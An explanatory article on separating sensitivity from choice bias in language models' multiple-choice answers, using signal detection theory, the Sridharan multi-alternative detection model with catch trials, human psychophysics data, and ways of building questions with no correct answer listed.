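# Separating sensitivity from choice bias in multiple-choice tests of language models: catch items and signal detection theory

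## What accuracy mixes together and how signal detection theory separates it

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers often test what language models know with multiple-choice questions, because a computer can mark the answers. They usually report accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picked the right option. Accuracy depends partly on sensitivity, which is how well the model tells right options from wrong ones. It also depends on bias, which is how readily the model picks a particular option whatever its content, such as the first in the list, the one labelled "A", or a closing "none of these". Experimental psychologists met the same problem in human observers, and since the 1950s they have used signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty,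 to measure sensitivity and bias separately.

### How a language model takes a multiple-choice test

In a common layout, the prompt contains the question, the options labelled A to D, and then the word "Answer:". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares this layout with two others. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester computes how probable each full answer text is as a continuation. A hybrid layout lists the options without letters and scores the full texts. Under cloze scoring, the language model never sees the other options, so their order cannot bias the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

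With lettered options, the tester can read a language model's answer in two ways. The tester can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and take the largest, or let the model write a reply and find the letter in it with a pattern-matching rule or a second language model. The first method isn't always possible, because many companies that sell access to a language model don't share its token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked options by probability for downloadable language models and used written replies for the others.

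The method used to read a model's answer can affect accuracy more than anything else. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one language model (Qwen3-14B, according to the experiment's log) in four ways on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used four-option test of academic and professional subjects. Three of them gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth read the letter probabilities at the very start of a chat-style reply and gave 21.1%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model's knowledge had not changed, but the answer letter did not reliably appear where the scorer looked for it. A similar mismatch lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 on Mistral-7B.

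Misreading a model's replies can also create an apparent bias. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), has "A" as its first token, so a tester who reads only that token records a choice of option A. Enough such replies would look like a bias toward the label "A". Two reading methods can also give nearly the same accuracy while disagreeing about individual answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared reading letter probabilities with reading the written reply on six language models. On MMLU, Mixtral 8x7b scored 65.9% by letter probabilities and 66.3% by written reply, yet the two methods disagreed about its answer on 9.0% of the questions. For Llama2-7b-Chat they disagreed on 51.4%. All of these disagreements affect an analysis of bias,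 because it uses every individual response, including wrong ones.

Some replies contain no readable letter. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), eight of nine language models gave a readable letter at least 97.8% of the time, but gpt-5.4-mini did so only 82.5% of the time because it sometimes reasoned at length first. Papers differ in how they score unreadable replies. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts them as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) either uses a language model judge to resolve them or excludes them from the total. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) records "no answer" and "several answers" as separate outcomes. This is the most useful approach for studying bias, because researchers need to distinguish a garbled reply from a decision not to choose.

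### What a percentage correct leaves out

Accuracy is the average score when each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. It doesn't show which wrong option the responder chose or how the responder reached a right answer.

On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly over the four positions, a responder that always picks the first option scores 25%, the same as one that picks at random. If every right answer is moved to the first position, the first-option responder scores 100% and the random one still scores 25%, although neither knows anything. A mild lean has a smaller effect of the same kind on a responder with real knowledge, helping on questions where the right answer is in the favoured position and hurting on the rest. Language models do lean in this way, and Wang and colleagues cited several studies of it in 2024. So when a new prompt or more training changes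 a language model's score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or its lean changed.

### The yes/no task

Signal detection theory is easiest to follow in a task with a single yes-or-no decision. Over many trials, an experimenter sometimes plays a faint tone and sometimes plays nothing, and after each trial the observer answers "yes, there was a tone" or "no". Trials with the tone are called signal trials, and those without it are called noise trials.

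The detection model assumes that each trial leaves the observer with a single number, the evidence for a signal. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline into one overall impression of whether a person is there. The evidence varies from trial to trial even when nothing outside has changed. On noise trials, which contain no signal, it is normally distributed, and because the scale is arbitrary, we can set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. On signal trials it is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of d. The distance d is the observer's sensitivity, which textbooks usually write as d′. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold c, called the criterion.

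A "yes" on a signal trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a noise trial is a false alarm. The remaining outcomes, misses and correct rejections, add no information, because they are what is left over in each row. Two rates therefore summarise the whole experiment:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of signal trials on which the observer says "yes".
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of noise trials on which the observer says "yes".

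Getting from these rates to d and c takes the z-transform. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the area below it. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. Now F is the area of the noise distribution above c. By symmetry that equals the area below −c, which means z(F) = −c. The signal distribution sits d further to the right, so the same step gives z(H) = d − c. Rearranging the two equations gives

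c = −z(F)

d = z(H) − z(F)

The false-alarm rate alone fixes the criterion, and the gap between the two transformed rates fixes the sensitivity.

### Two conventions for the criterion

The criterion c states how much evidence the observer demands, measured from the noise mean. It doesn't show directly whether the observer leans towards "yes" or "no", because that depends on where the signal distribution lies. The natural neutral point is d/2, where the two curves cross and a given amount of evidence is equally likely on either kind of trial. An observer whose threshold sits there misses signals exactly as often as they raise false alarms. Subtracting the neutral point gives the centred criterion:

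c − d/2 = −z(F) − ½[z(H) − z(F)] = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Zero means no lean, a negative value a lean towards "yes", and a positive value a lean towards "no".

The literature uses the letter c for both quantities, which often causes confusion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use it for the centred version and note that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of every value. Researchers who have applied the yes/no formulas to language models also use the centred version. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) treats a language model's decisions about when to act in the same way. Here c still means the distance from the noise mean, and "centred criterion" is written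 out in full.

The choice between the two measures can change the conclusion about bias. Suppose an observer holds c at 0.84 while practice raises d from 1.68 to 2.68. The false-alarm rate stays at 20%, and the observer demands as much evidence as before. The centred criterion nevertheless drops from 0 to −0.5, because the neutral point has moved to the right. Someone who looked only at the centred criterion could report a new lean towards "yes", even though the observer's threshold hasn't changed.

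### Two responders with the same sensitivity

Responder A says "yes" on 80% of signal trials and 20% of noise trials. Responder B says "yes" on 95% of signal trials and 48.5% of noise trials. Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of accuracy on signal trials and accuracy on noise trials.

| | Responder A | Responder B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.485 |
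| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| Sensitivity d | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion c | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Centred criterion | 0 | −0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Under the detection model, A and B separate signal from noise equally well, but B says "yes" on much weaker evidence. A's balanced accuracy is nevertheless seven points higher. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a similar example from a face-memory test, in which two people with the same sensitivity of 2.0 score 84% and 74%.

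Plain accuracy is even more erratic because it depends on the proportion of trials that contain a signal. If nine trials in ten contain one, A scores 80% and B about 91%. If only one in ten does, A still scores 80% but B falls to about 56%. B scores higher than A whenever signals make up more than roughly two thirds of the trials. On a test made entirely of signal trials, B would score 95% and A 80%.

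The old correction for guessing, (H − F)/(1 − F), gives 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B, the opposite ranking to balanced accuracy. Wixted argues that every measure built from a single pair of rates depends on a theory, and that the theory behind percent correct mostly goes unstated. The correction for guessing assumes that a signal either registers or doesn't, and that the observer purely guesses when it doesn't. Under that assumption, the hit rate should rise in a straight line with the false-alarm rate as the observer becomes more willing to say "yes". The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* reports that experiments give a bowed curve, as signal detection theory predicts. That is a good reason to prefer d for human observers, but not necessarily for language models, whose curves could in principle have a different shape.

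The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either assumption fails, d will vary with bias. A plain yes/no experiment can't test these assumptions, because it yields only two rates and the detection model has two unknowns, so the model fits any result perfectly. Testing them requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings.

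A hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 also prevents a finite estimate of d, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four outcome counts before computing the rates, so zero false alarms in 20 noise trials becomes 0.5 out of 21, or about 2.4%. When a language model almost never errs, the estimate of d depends heavily on this correction and on the number of questions.

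### Why a test needs catch trials

Everything above depends on F, which can be measured only on trials without a signal. Wixted imagines someone who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The person may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say "yes" to every face. We can tell which only by mixing new faces in among the old ones.

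Experiments with several possible targets also need trials without a target. *Distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection tasks* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2014) analysed tasks in which a visual target can appear in one of several places on a screen and the observer reports where. On some trials, called catch trials, no target appears, and the observer earns the reward by choosing no location. An observer who demands little evidence before choosing a particular place will keep choosing it on catch trials.

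A standard four-option question has no signal-absent case. One of the listed answers is always correct, so picking something is always the right policy, and the responder usually has no way to decline. A wrong pick is therefore not a false alarm in the sense above, because the correct option was also available. The responder may have had little evidence for the correct option, or it may have needed even less evidence to choose the other one.

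Psychologists call this design forced choice. Its reputation for being free of bias is justified only if the responder does not favour any of the alternatives beforehand, as Stanislaw and Todorov state. Landy notes that when a signal comes in one of two time intervals, observers frequently prefer one interval over the other. Percent correct in forced choice is also a single number, so, as the National Academies point out, nobody can compute both a sensitivity and a criterion from it. Breaking the score down by the position of the right answer can reveal a preference for one position over another, but it can't show how much evidence the responder requires before choosing any answer. Measuring that requires catch items, which are questions with no correct answer listed, and a permitted way to choose none of the answers.

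Sridharan and colleagues extended the yes/no detection model to tasks with any number of locations, giving each location its own sensitivity and criterion. No published study appears to have fitted their model to a language model's answers. The case for separating sensitivity from choice bias in language models' multiple-choice answers therefore still relies on combining results from psychophysics with separate measurements on language models, and parts of it are inference.

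## The detection model for several options with catch trials

In the tasks that Sridharan and colleagues analysed, the target might be a striped patch that flashes briefly on a screen. The observer should then look towards the place where it appeared, or keep looking at the centre on a catch trial, when no patch appears. With two possible places, there are three kinds of trial and three possible responses. The response table shows how often each response follows each kind of trial.

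| | Chose location 1 | Chose location 2 | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at location 1 | hit | misidentification | miss |
| Target at location 2 | misidentification | hit | miss |
| No target (catch trial) | false alarm at 1 | false alarm at 2 | correct rejection |

In a multiple-choice test, the locations correspond to the listed options and the target to the correct answer. Each location in this task has its own false-alarm rate, whereas a yes/no experiment has only one. The separate rates make it possible to measure a preference for one location over another. A detection model for this task has to give a probability for each of the nine cells.

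### Why two yes/no models are not enough

A two-stage model doesn't predict how false alarms split between the two locations. In this model, the observer first decides whether there was a target anywhere, which resembles an ordinary yes/no task, and then, if so, where it was, which resembles an ordinary forced choice. The yes/no stage gives only one false-alarm rate and one miss rate for both locations together, but an observer who favours location 1 will raise more false alarms there than at location 2.

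Separate yes/no models for each location, each with its own sensitivity and criterion, give separate false-alarm and miss rates. But the observer can give only one response, and these models don't specify which one when the evidence passes the criterion at both locations.

If both criteria are 0.5 and the sensitivity is 1.5, the evidence passes both criteria on about 26% of trials with a target and about 10% of catch trials, so this case isn't rare. We could add a rule that the observer guesses between the two locations, but any such rule would change the proportions throughout the table. The false-alarm rate at location 1 would no longer be the probability that the evidence there exceeds its criterion, because some of those trials would end in a choice of location 2. The yes/no formulas would therefore give wrong answers.

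### Evidence, criteria and the decision rule

Sridharan and colleagues keep a separate quantity of evidence for each location but have the observer make a single decision from all of them. The evidence at location i is

Wᵢ = dᵢXᵢ + eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is 1 if the target is at location i and 0 if it isn't. Each trial has at most one target, so at most one Xᵢ is 1. The noise eᵢ varies from trial to trial, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent across locations. The sensitivity dᵢ is how much a target at location i raises the average evidence there. On a catch trial every Xᵢ is 0, so the evidence at every location is only noise.

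The observer has a criterion cᵢ for each location, and decides as follows:

- If Wᵢ − cᵢ is positive for at least one location, choose the location where it is largest.
- Otherwise, choose none.

Suppose the criteria are c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 1, and one trial produces W₁ = 0.9 and W₂ = 1.5. The evidence exceeds the criterion by 0.7 at location 1 and by 0.5 at location 2. The observer chooses location 1 because the evidence there exceeds its criterion by more, even though the evidence for location 2 is stronger. The detection model defines choice bias as a lower criterion for one option, which lets the observer choose that option on less evidence.

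With two locations, we can draw the rule on a graph with W₁ on the horizontal axis and W₂ on the vertical axis. A vertical line at c₁ and a horizontal line at c₂ mark off the lower left region, where the response is "none". A diagonal runs up and to the right from the corner where these lines meet, separating choices of location 1 from choices of location 2. Lowering c₁ moves the corner to the left, so the region for location 1 expands into both the "none" region and the region for location 2. Four options would need a four-dimensional graph with ten boundaries, four between an option and "none" and six between pairs of options.

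Experimenters often vary how strong the target is, for example by changing its contrast. Sridharan and colleagues then give each location a separate sensitivity for each strength but only one criterion. If strong and weak targets come in random order, the observer doesn't know which is coming and so can't adjust the criterion in advance.

### From parameters to response probabilities

The simplest probability to work out is that of "none", which requires the evidence to stay below the criterion at every location. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, which makes Φ the reverse of the z-transform. At location k the evidence stays below the criterion with probability Φ(cₖ − dₖXₖ). Because the noise is independent across locations, we can multiply:

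P(none) = ∏ Φ(cₖ − dₖXₖ)

Because the product runs over all locations, adding locations raises the overall false alarm rate even if the criterion at each location stays the same. With one location and a criterion of 1, the observer raises a false alarm on 16% of catch trials. With four locations and the same criterion at each, P(none) on a catch trial is 0.84⁴, or about 0.50, so the observer raises a false alarm on about half of the catch trials.

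For the probability of choosing location i, let t be the amount by which the evidence there exceeds its criterion. The observer chooses location i if t is positive and every other location falls short of it:

P(i) = ∫ φ(t + cᵢ − dᵢXᵢ) ∏ Φ(t + cₖ − dₖXₖ) dt

The integral runs over all positive values of t, and the product over all locations except i. The function φ is the standard normal density. The first factor is the density for location i exceeding its criterion by exactly t, and the product is the probability that no other location exceeds its own criterion by more than t. The integral has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate it numerically and quickly.

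Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Supplemental Data*, simulate an observer who is equally sensitive at two locations (d₁ = d₂ = 1) but leans strongly towards location 1 (c₁ = −0.25 and c₂ = 0.75). The equations give this observer the following response probabilities:

| | Chose location 1 | Chose location 2 | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at location 1 | 0.858 | 0.061 | 0.082 |
| Target at location 2 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.161 |
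| No target | 0.551 | 0.139 | 0.310 |

The hit rate is 86% at location 1 and only 42% at location 2, though the observer detects targets equally well at both. When the target is at location 2, the observer is as likely to choose location 1 as location 2. The last row shows the bias, because with no target the observer still chooses location 1 on 55% of trials and location 2 on only 14%.

If we apply the separate yes/no formulas to each location's hit rate and false-alarm rate in this table, we get sensitivities of 0.94 and 0.88 instead of 1 and 1, and criteria of −0.13 and 1.09 instead of −0.25 and 0.75. The errors in sensitivity are modest here, but the formulas exaggerate the difference between the criteria by about a fifth.

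### Why only one set of parameters fits a given table

Sridharan and colleagues prove that their detection model is identifiable, which means that only one set of sensitivities and criteria can produce a given set of response probabilities. Without this property, different combinations of sensitivity and bias could produce the same response table, and estimates of them would mean little. The proof covers the criteria first and then the sensitivities.

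Catch trials have no target, so the sensitivities drop out of the equations and the last row of the table depends only on the criteria. With two locations, only one pair of criteria can produce a given last row. Suppose two different pairs produced the same row. One pair must have a lower criterion at location 1 than the other. A lower criterion there makes "none" rarer, so that pair must also have a higher criterion at location 2 to keep "none" equally common. But both differences push responses towards location 1, which would make false alarms there more frequent, so the rows would differ.

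Sridharan and colleagues extend the proof to more locations by induction and reach the same kind of contradiction. Keeping the false-alarm rate at every location unchanged would require all the criteria to move in the same direction, but keeping the rate of "none" unchanged would require at least one to move the other way.

Once the catch row has fixed the criteria, the hit rate at each location depends on only one unknown, the sensitivity there. The hit rate always rises with sensitivity, so each hit rate corresponds to exactly one sensitivity. In the example above, where the criteria are −0.25 and 0.75, a hit rate of 85.8% at location 1 means that d₁ = 1.

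Unlike the yes/no model, the detection model can be tested against the data, because the table contains more independent proportions than the model has parameters. Each row must add up to 1, so a table for two locations contains six independent proportions, while the model has four parameters. A table for four locations contains twenty independent proportions, and the model has eight parameters. If the model is wrong about how the observer decides, there may be no choice of parameters that fits all twenty proportions.

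The proof holds for any continuous noise distributions that cover the whole range of evidence, not only normal ones. However, the analyst has to specify the distributions in advance, and a different choice would give different sensitivities from the same table. The proof also applies to exact probabilities. Real counts contain sampling error, so an analyst looks for the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. Sridharan and colleagues could not prove that the likelihood has only one peak, although in their simulations the search reached the same answer from different starting points.

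### When the rule is the best one to use

An observer who wanted as many correct responses as possible would work out, on each trial, which event was most probable given the evidence, and report that event. Sridharan and colleagues show that the rule above does exactly this if the noise is normal, independent and equally variable everywhere, and if the sensitivity is the same at all locations. The criteria must also have the right values. If pᵢ is the share of trials with a target at location i and p₀ is the share of catch trials, the best criterion is

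cᵢ = d/2 − ln(pᵢ/p₀)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm. When targets at each location are exactly as common as catch trials, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is d/2, the neutral point of the yes/no task.

The best criterion depends strongly on the mix of trials. With four locations, a sensitivity of 1.5 and all five kinds of trial equally common, it is 0.75. If half of the trials are catch trials and the other half are split equally among the four target locations, it rises to 1.67. As catch trials become rarer, the best criterion falls without limit, and an observer who knows there are no catch trials should never choose "none". A low criterion may therefore be a sensible response to the experiment rather than the observer's habit. Likewise, an observer who knows that targets appear more often at location 1 should set a lower criterion there.

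The rule also stays optimal when correct responses to different events bring different rewards, provided that all wrong responses, including misses and choices of the wrong location, carry the same penalty.

If sensitivities differ between locations, the boundaries between each location and "none" remain optimal, but the boundaries between locations do not. The best observer would compare dᵢ(Wᵢ − cᵢ) across locations, because a unit of evidence is more informative where targets have a larger effect. Suppose d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, and the evidence exceeds the criterion by 0.6 at location 1 and by 0.9 at location 2. Under the rule of Sridharan and colleagues, the observer chooses location 2. The best observer compares 1.2 with 0.9 and chooses location 1. Researchers can still fit the detection model and identify its parameters when sensitivities differ, but they can no longer argue that a well-adapted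 observer would follow exactly this decision rule.

### What catch trials add

Sridharan and colleagues give a case in which an experiment without catch trials can't separate sensitivity from bias at all. There are two locations and one strength of target, and the observer must always choose one of the locations. Only the difference between the criteria then matters, so let b = c₂ − c₁. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

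P(choose 1 when the target is at 1) = Φ((d₁ + b)/√2)

P(choose 1 when the target is at 2) = Φ((b − d₂)/√2)

The experiment yields two proportions, but there are three unknowns: d₁, d₂ and b. Without the "none" response, the simulated observer from above, with d₁ = d₂ = 1 and b = 1, is right on 92% of trials with the target at location 1 and on 50% with the target at location 2. An unbiased observer with d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0 would have the same two proportions, so more trials of the same kind cannot distinguish the two observers.

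Catch trials distinguish the two observers, because with no target on the screen the biased observer chooses location 1 on 76% of trials and the unbiased observer on 50%. Catch trials would therefore reveal the difference between the two criteria even without a "none" response. To find each criterion separately, the observer must also be able to answer "none".

Varying the strength of the targets doesn't solve the problem by itself. Each new strength adds two proportions to the data but also two unknown sensitivities, so there is always one more unknown than there are proportions. A researcher could avoid this by assuming a particular curve linking strength to sensitivity, but the estimates would then depend on that curve.

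With four options, counting parameters doesn't rule out identification. A forced-choice table has four rows with three independent proportions each, which gives twelve proportions to estimate seven unknowns, namely four sensitivities and three differences between criteria. The wrong answers also provide evidence of bias. When the target is at location 1, locations 2 and 3 are both wrong, so if the observer chooses one of them more often than the other, only bias can explain the difference under the detection model. This comparison isn't possible with two locations, because there is only one wrong answer.

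The identifiability proof by Sridharan and colleagues starts from the catch row, which an ordinary forced-choice test lacks. They say the proof carries over to forced choice, except with two locations, but the comparison of wrong answers is a better reason to expect identifiability with four options.

Catch trials therefore give a four-option test a fixed origin, which is where the evidence lies when there is no target. Researchers can measure each criterion from that point, rather than only the differences between criteria. Sridharan and colleagues also cite earlier work by the psychologists Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana, which found that catch trials reduce the standard errors of the estimates.

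Precision matters most for an observer who rarely makes mistakes. When a target is strong, the evidence for it usually wins whatever the criteria are, so the predictions for biased and unbiased observers are nearly the same. Bias affects responses most when the evidence is weak, and on a catch trial the target's strength is zero. The observer needs a reason to use "none", but Sridharan and colleagues warn against making the reward for it too large, because an observer might then answer "none" to every weak target, leaving too little data to estimate sensitivity to such targets.

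### DeCarlo's model for forced choice

Analyses of forced-choice experiments also need to allow for bias. Sridharan and colleagues cite Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), who reanalysed 17 past experiments with two time intervals and found little evidence that the design is unbiased. They also mention a three-interval experiment in which observers were right more often about the third interval than about the first, which could have been due to either bias or a difference in sensitivity.

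Lawrence DeCarlo's *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (2012) gives a detection model for this case. It uses the same kind of evidence but has no "none" response. Each option has a bias bᵢ, and the observer chooses the option with the largest Wᵢ + bᵢ. Adding the same amount to every bias doesn't change the choice, so one bias must be set to zero. With four options, that leaves three biases to estimate.

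Sridharan and colleagues show that DeCarlo's model is a special case of their detection model. If all the criteria become very low while the differences between them stay the same, the evidence always passes at least one criterion, so the probability of "none" shrinks to zero and the equations reduce to DeCarlo's. The best criteria also fall without limit as catch trials disappear, so an ideal observer would move from Sridharan's model to DeCarlo's if the experimenter removed the catch trials.

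DeCarlo's method estimates a bias for each option but a single sensitivity for all of them, according to *Auditory Sketches*, a study of whether listeners can recognise heavily simplified sounds. That study used four categories of sound and extended the equations to give each category its own sensitivity. DeCarlo later applied the approach to educational testing. In *On Joining a Signal Detection Choice Model with Response Time Models* (DeCarlo, 2021), an examinee picks the alternative that seems most plausible, and how plausible an alternative seems depends partly on whether the examinee knows the item. This is the closest human precedent for applying signal detection theory to a language model's multiple-choice answers, although the basic forced-choice design has no catch items.

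### When "none" means "I can't tell which"

Observers may also choose none of the options because they can't tell which one is right. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's indecision model describes this for tasks with two options and a third response. In its basic form, the observer compares W₁ with W₂ and gives the third response whenever they differ by less than a fixed amount. In the detection model of Sridharan and colleagues, the third response means instead that neither option seems to contain a target.

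Suppose that both criteria in the detection model are 1, and that the indecision model requires a difference of at least 0.5.

| Evidence on the trial | Detection model of Sridharan and colleagues | Indecision model |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ = 2.4, W₂ = 2.2 | location 1 | none |
| W₁ = 0.3, W₂ = −1.2 | none | location 1 |

When the evidence is strong for both options, an observer who knows that there is at most one target can infer that a target was probably present, and might as well name the likelier location. The indecision model predicts that the observer declines instead. When the evidence is weak for both, it predicts that the observer names the option with the stronger evidence.

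A sensible observer's choice between these strategies should depend on the penalties for different errors. If choosing the wrong location is penalized much more than missing a target, holding back when two locations look equally good is reasonable, as in the indecision model. If both errors are penalized equally, holding back gains nothing. Sridharan and colleagues think this is true of most attention experiments, since the observer goes without a reward after any error. They also allow that people may mix the two strategies, answering "none" to faint targets because nothing seems to be there and to clear ones because they can't decide between two locations.

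The wording of the "none" response therefore matters. Choosing "None of these is correct" is a different decision from choosing "I'm not sure", and the detection model of Sridharan and colleagues applies to the first. They suggest that future experiments could let observers report absence and uncertainty separately.

### Tests with human observers

Sridharan and colleagues tested their detection model on data that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had already published. In the larger experiment, 18 observers each completed 600 trials. Each trial had two time intervals of about half a second each. A faint target appeared in the first interval on 200 trials, in the second on 200, and in neither on the remaining 200. Observers pressed one of two keys to indicate which interval had contained the target, or a third key if they couldn't tell.

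Both detection models began with three parameters. Sridharan and colleagues' model had a criterion for each interval and one sensitivity for both. The indecision model had one sensitivity, one criterion and a finger-error term, the probability of pressing the wrong key by accident. A detection model counted as fitting an observer's data if a statistical test did not reject it at the 5% level.

| Detection model | Parameters | Observers fitted, out of 18 |
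|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and colleagues | sensitivity, two criteria | 16 |
| Indecision | sensitivity, one criterion, finger errors | 14 |
| Indecision with bias | sensitivity, two criteria, finger errors | 17 |
| Indecision with bias, no finger errors | sensitivity, two criteria | 6 |

The original indecision model assumed that observers treated both intervals alike, which seems to explain why it failed for four of them. These four gave the third response at markedly different rates depending on which interval held the target. Allowing a separate criterion for each interval increased the number of observers the indecision model fitted to 17, but added a fourth parameter. Of two standard scores that weigh fit against the number of parameters, one showed no reliable difference between the detection models, and the other slightly favoured that of Sridharan and colleagues.

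The indecision model depended heavily on its finger-error term. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had included the term as a minor correction, and for most observers they estimated that fewer than about 5% of responses were slips. But when Sridharan and colleagues removed it, the model failed for 12 of the 18 observers and its estimates of sensitivity fell. Their own detection model had worked without the term, and when they added one, the estimated slip rate was below 0.1% for 16 observers and below 2% for the other two.

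The reason is where each model places the boundaries between responses. In the indecision model, a band of "can't tell" separates the two intervals, so the evidence has to cross the whole band before an observer names the wrong one. That rarely happens, so slips of the finger have to account for many of the errors. In the detection model of Sridharan and colleagues, the two intervals share a boundary, and ordinary noise can carry the evidence across it. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because each detection model fits well under its own assumptions. They suggest measuring the slips independently, for example by asking the observers afterwards.

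With finger errors included, the two detection models gave similar sensitivities and closely matching estimates of bias (R² = 0.89), so for most purposes the choice between them made little difference. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to measure bias, but it also means that the experiment was a poor test of which strategy people were using. The instructions said the third key was for uncertainty, while the large share of catch trials encouraged observers to use it to report the absence of a signal.

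The other data set was less favourable to the model at first. Two observers judged whether a vertical line was longer or shorter than a horizontal one, and could press a third key if they were undecided. Each completed 1,600 trials, with the vertical line sometimes above the horizontal and sometimes below. Because the observers were comparing two lines rather than looking for a target, Sridharan and colleagues changed their rule so that "none" meant the lines seemed nearly equal in length.

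The indecision model fitted these data better. On a score where lower is better and a difference of a few points matters, it scored 30 points lower for one observer and 8 points lower for the other. Adding a finger-error term to the detection model of Sridharan and colleagues did not improve its fit. The detection model's errors followed a regular pattern, which prompted the addition of a parameter that let the two lines influence each other, so that a longer vertical line made the horizontal one look shorter. With this parameter added, the indecision model's lead shrank to 3 points for one observer, and it trailed by 1 point for the other.

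The improvement shows that the framework can accommodate competition between options, but Sridharan and colleagues chose the extra parameter after seeing how the earlier version had failed, and they had only two observers. The version with independent evidence did not fit well when the task was to compare two things directly, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming independence.

Neither data set had more than two options. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, Banerjee, Grover and colleagues (2019) applied the detection model to a task with four locations and a 5×5 response table, the size that a four-option test with a "none" response would need. Thirty observers watched four striped patches, one of which might change its angle, while an arrow pointed to the most likely location of a change. The model fitted every observer's table. It also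 predicted the other cells well when the researchers estimated its parameters from hits and false alarms alone.

These results are weaker than they sound, because even a mistaken detection model could pass the test with so little data. Most observers completed 288 trials, and the researchers spread the changes over four locations and six sizes. That left about three trials for each size of change at the least likely locations.

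Sensitivity was highest at the location the arrow pointed to and did not differ reliably among the others, but bias followed the odds of a change more closely and was stronger at the second likeliest location than at the two least likely ones. Banerjee and colleagues also found that observers with higher sensitivity at the indicated location had higher criteria there, as expected from the formula for the best criterion. Their centred criteria showed no reliable relationship with sensitivity. Anyone who looked only at the uncentred criterion might have concluded that the more sensitive observers were less inclined to choose that location.

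### The assumptions

The detection model depends on several assumptions, and any of them could fail even for a human observer:

- Each option produces its own quantity of evidence inside the observer, which nobody yet knows how to test directly, according to *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*.
- The noise in the evidence for one option is independent of the noise in the evidence for the others.
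- A target raises the evidence for its own option and leaves the evidence for the others unchanged.
- The evidence follows a normal distribution, which the proof of identifiability doesn't need but the usual estimates do.
- The evidence for an option varies equally from trial to trial whether or not that option is the target.
- The observer compares options by how far each exceeds its criterion, which makes the boundaries between responses straight.
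- The criteria stay the same from trial to trial, since the analysis would otherwise mistake their movement for noise and underestimate sensitivity.
- The criterion for an option does not depend on how strong the target is.
- The observer never responds at random through inattention or by pressing the wrong key, unless the researcher adds a term for such lapses.
- No trial contains more than one target.

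## Making questions that have no correct answer listed

The detection model's criteria come from catch trials, so a tester has to make catch items by altering ordinary benchmark questions. The test also needs answerable items in the same format, each with exactly one correct answer listed.

Two error rates summarise the results. The false-answer rate is the share of catch items that the language model answers. The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable items on which it declines to answer or chooses "none".

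### Four ways to remove the answer

Suppose a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold and lists Ag, Au, Fe and Cu. The table shows four ways to make a catch item from it, and what could help a responder that knows no chemistry recognize each one. A "none option" is a printed choice saying that none of the listed answers is correct.

| Construction | Answerable item | Catch item | What gives the catch item away |
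|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct option with a none option | Ag, Au, Fe, Cu | Ag, none, Fe, Cu | "None" appears only when it is right |
| Delete the correct option and print a none option on every item | Ag, Au, Fe, Cu, none | Ag, Fe, Cu, none | The list is shorter |
| Delete the correct option and allow "none" only in the instructions | Ag, Au, Fe, Cu | Ag, Fe, Cu | The list is shorter |
| Use unrelated options | Ag, Au, Fe, Cu, none | Paris, Tuesday, seven, green, none | The options don't fit the question |

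The first leak is the most serious, because a responder could get every catch item right by choosing "none" whenever it appeared. Replacing a wrong answer on each answerable item with a none option prevents this. Deleting one wrong answer from each answerable item in the second construction gives the same lists.

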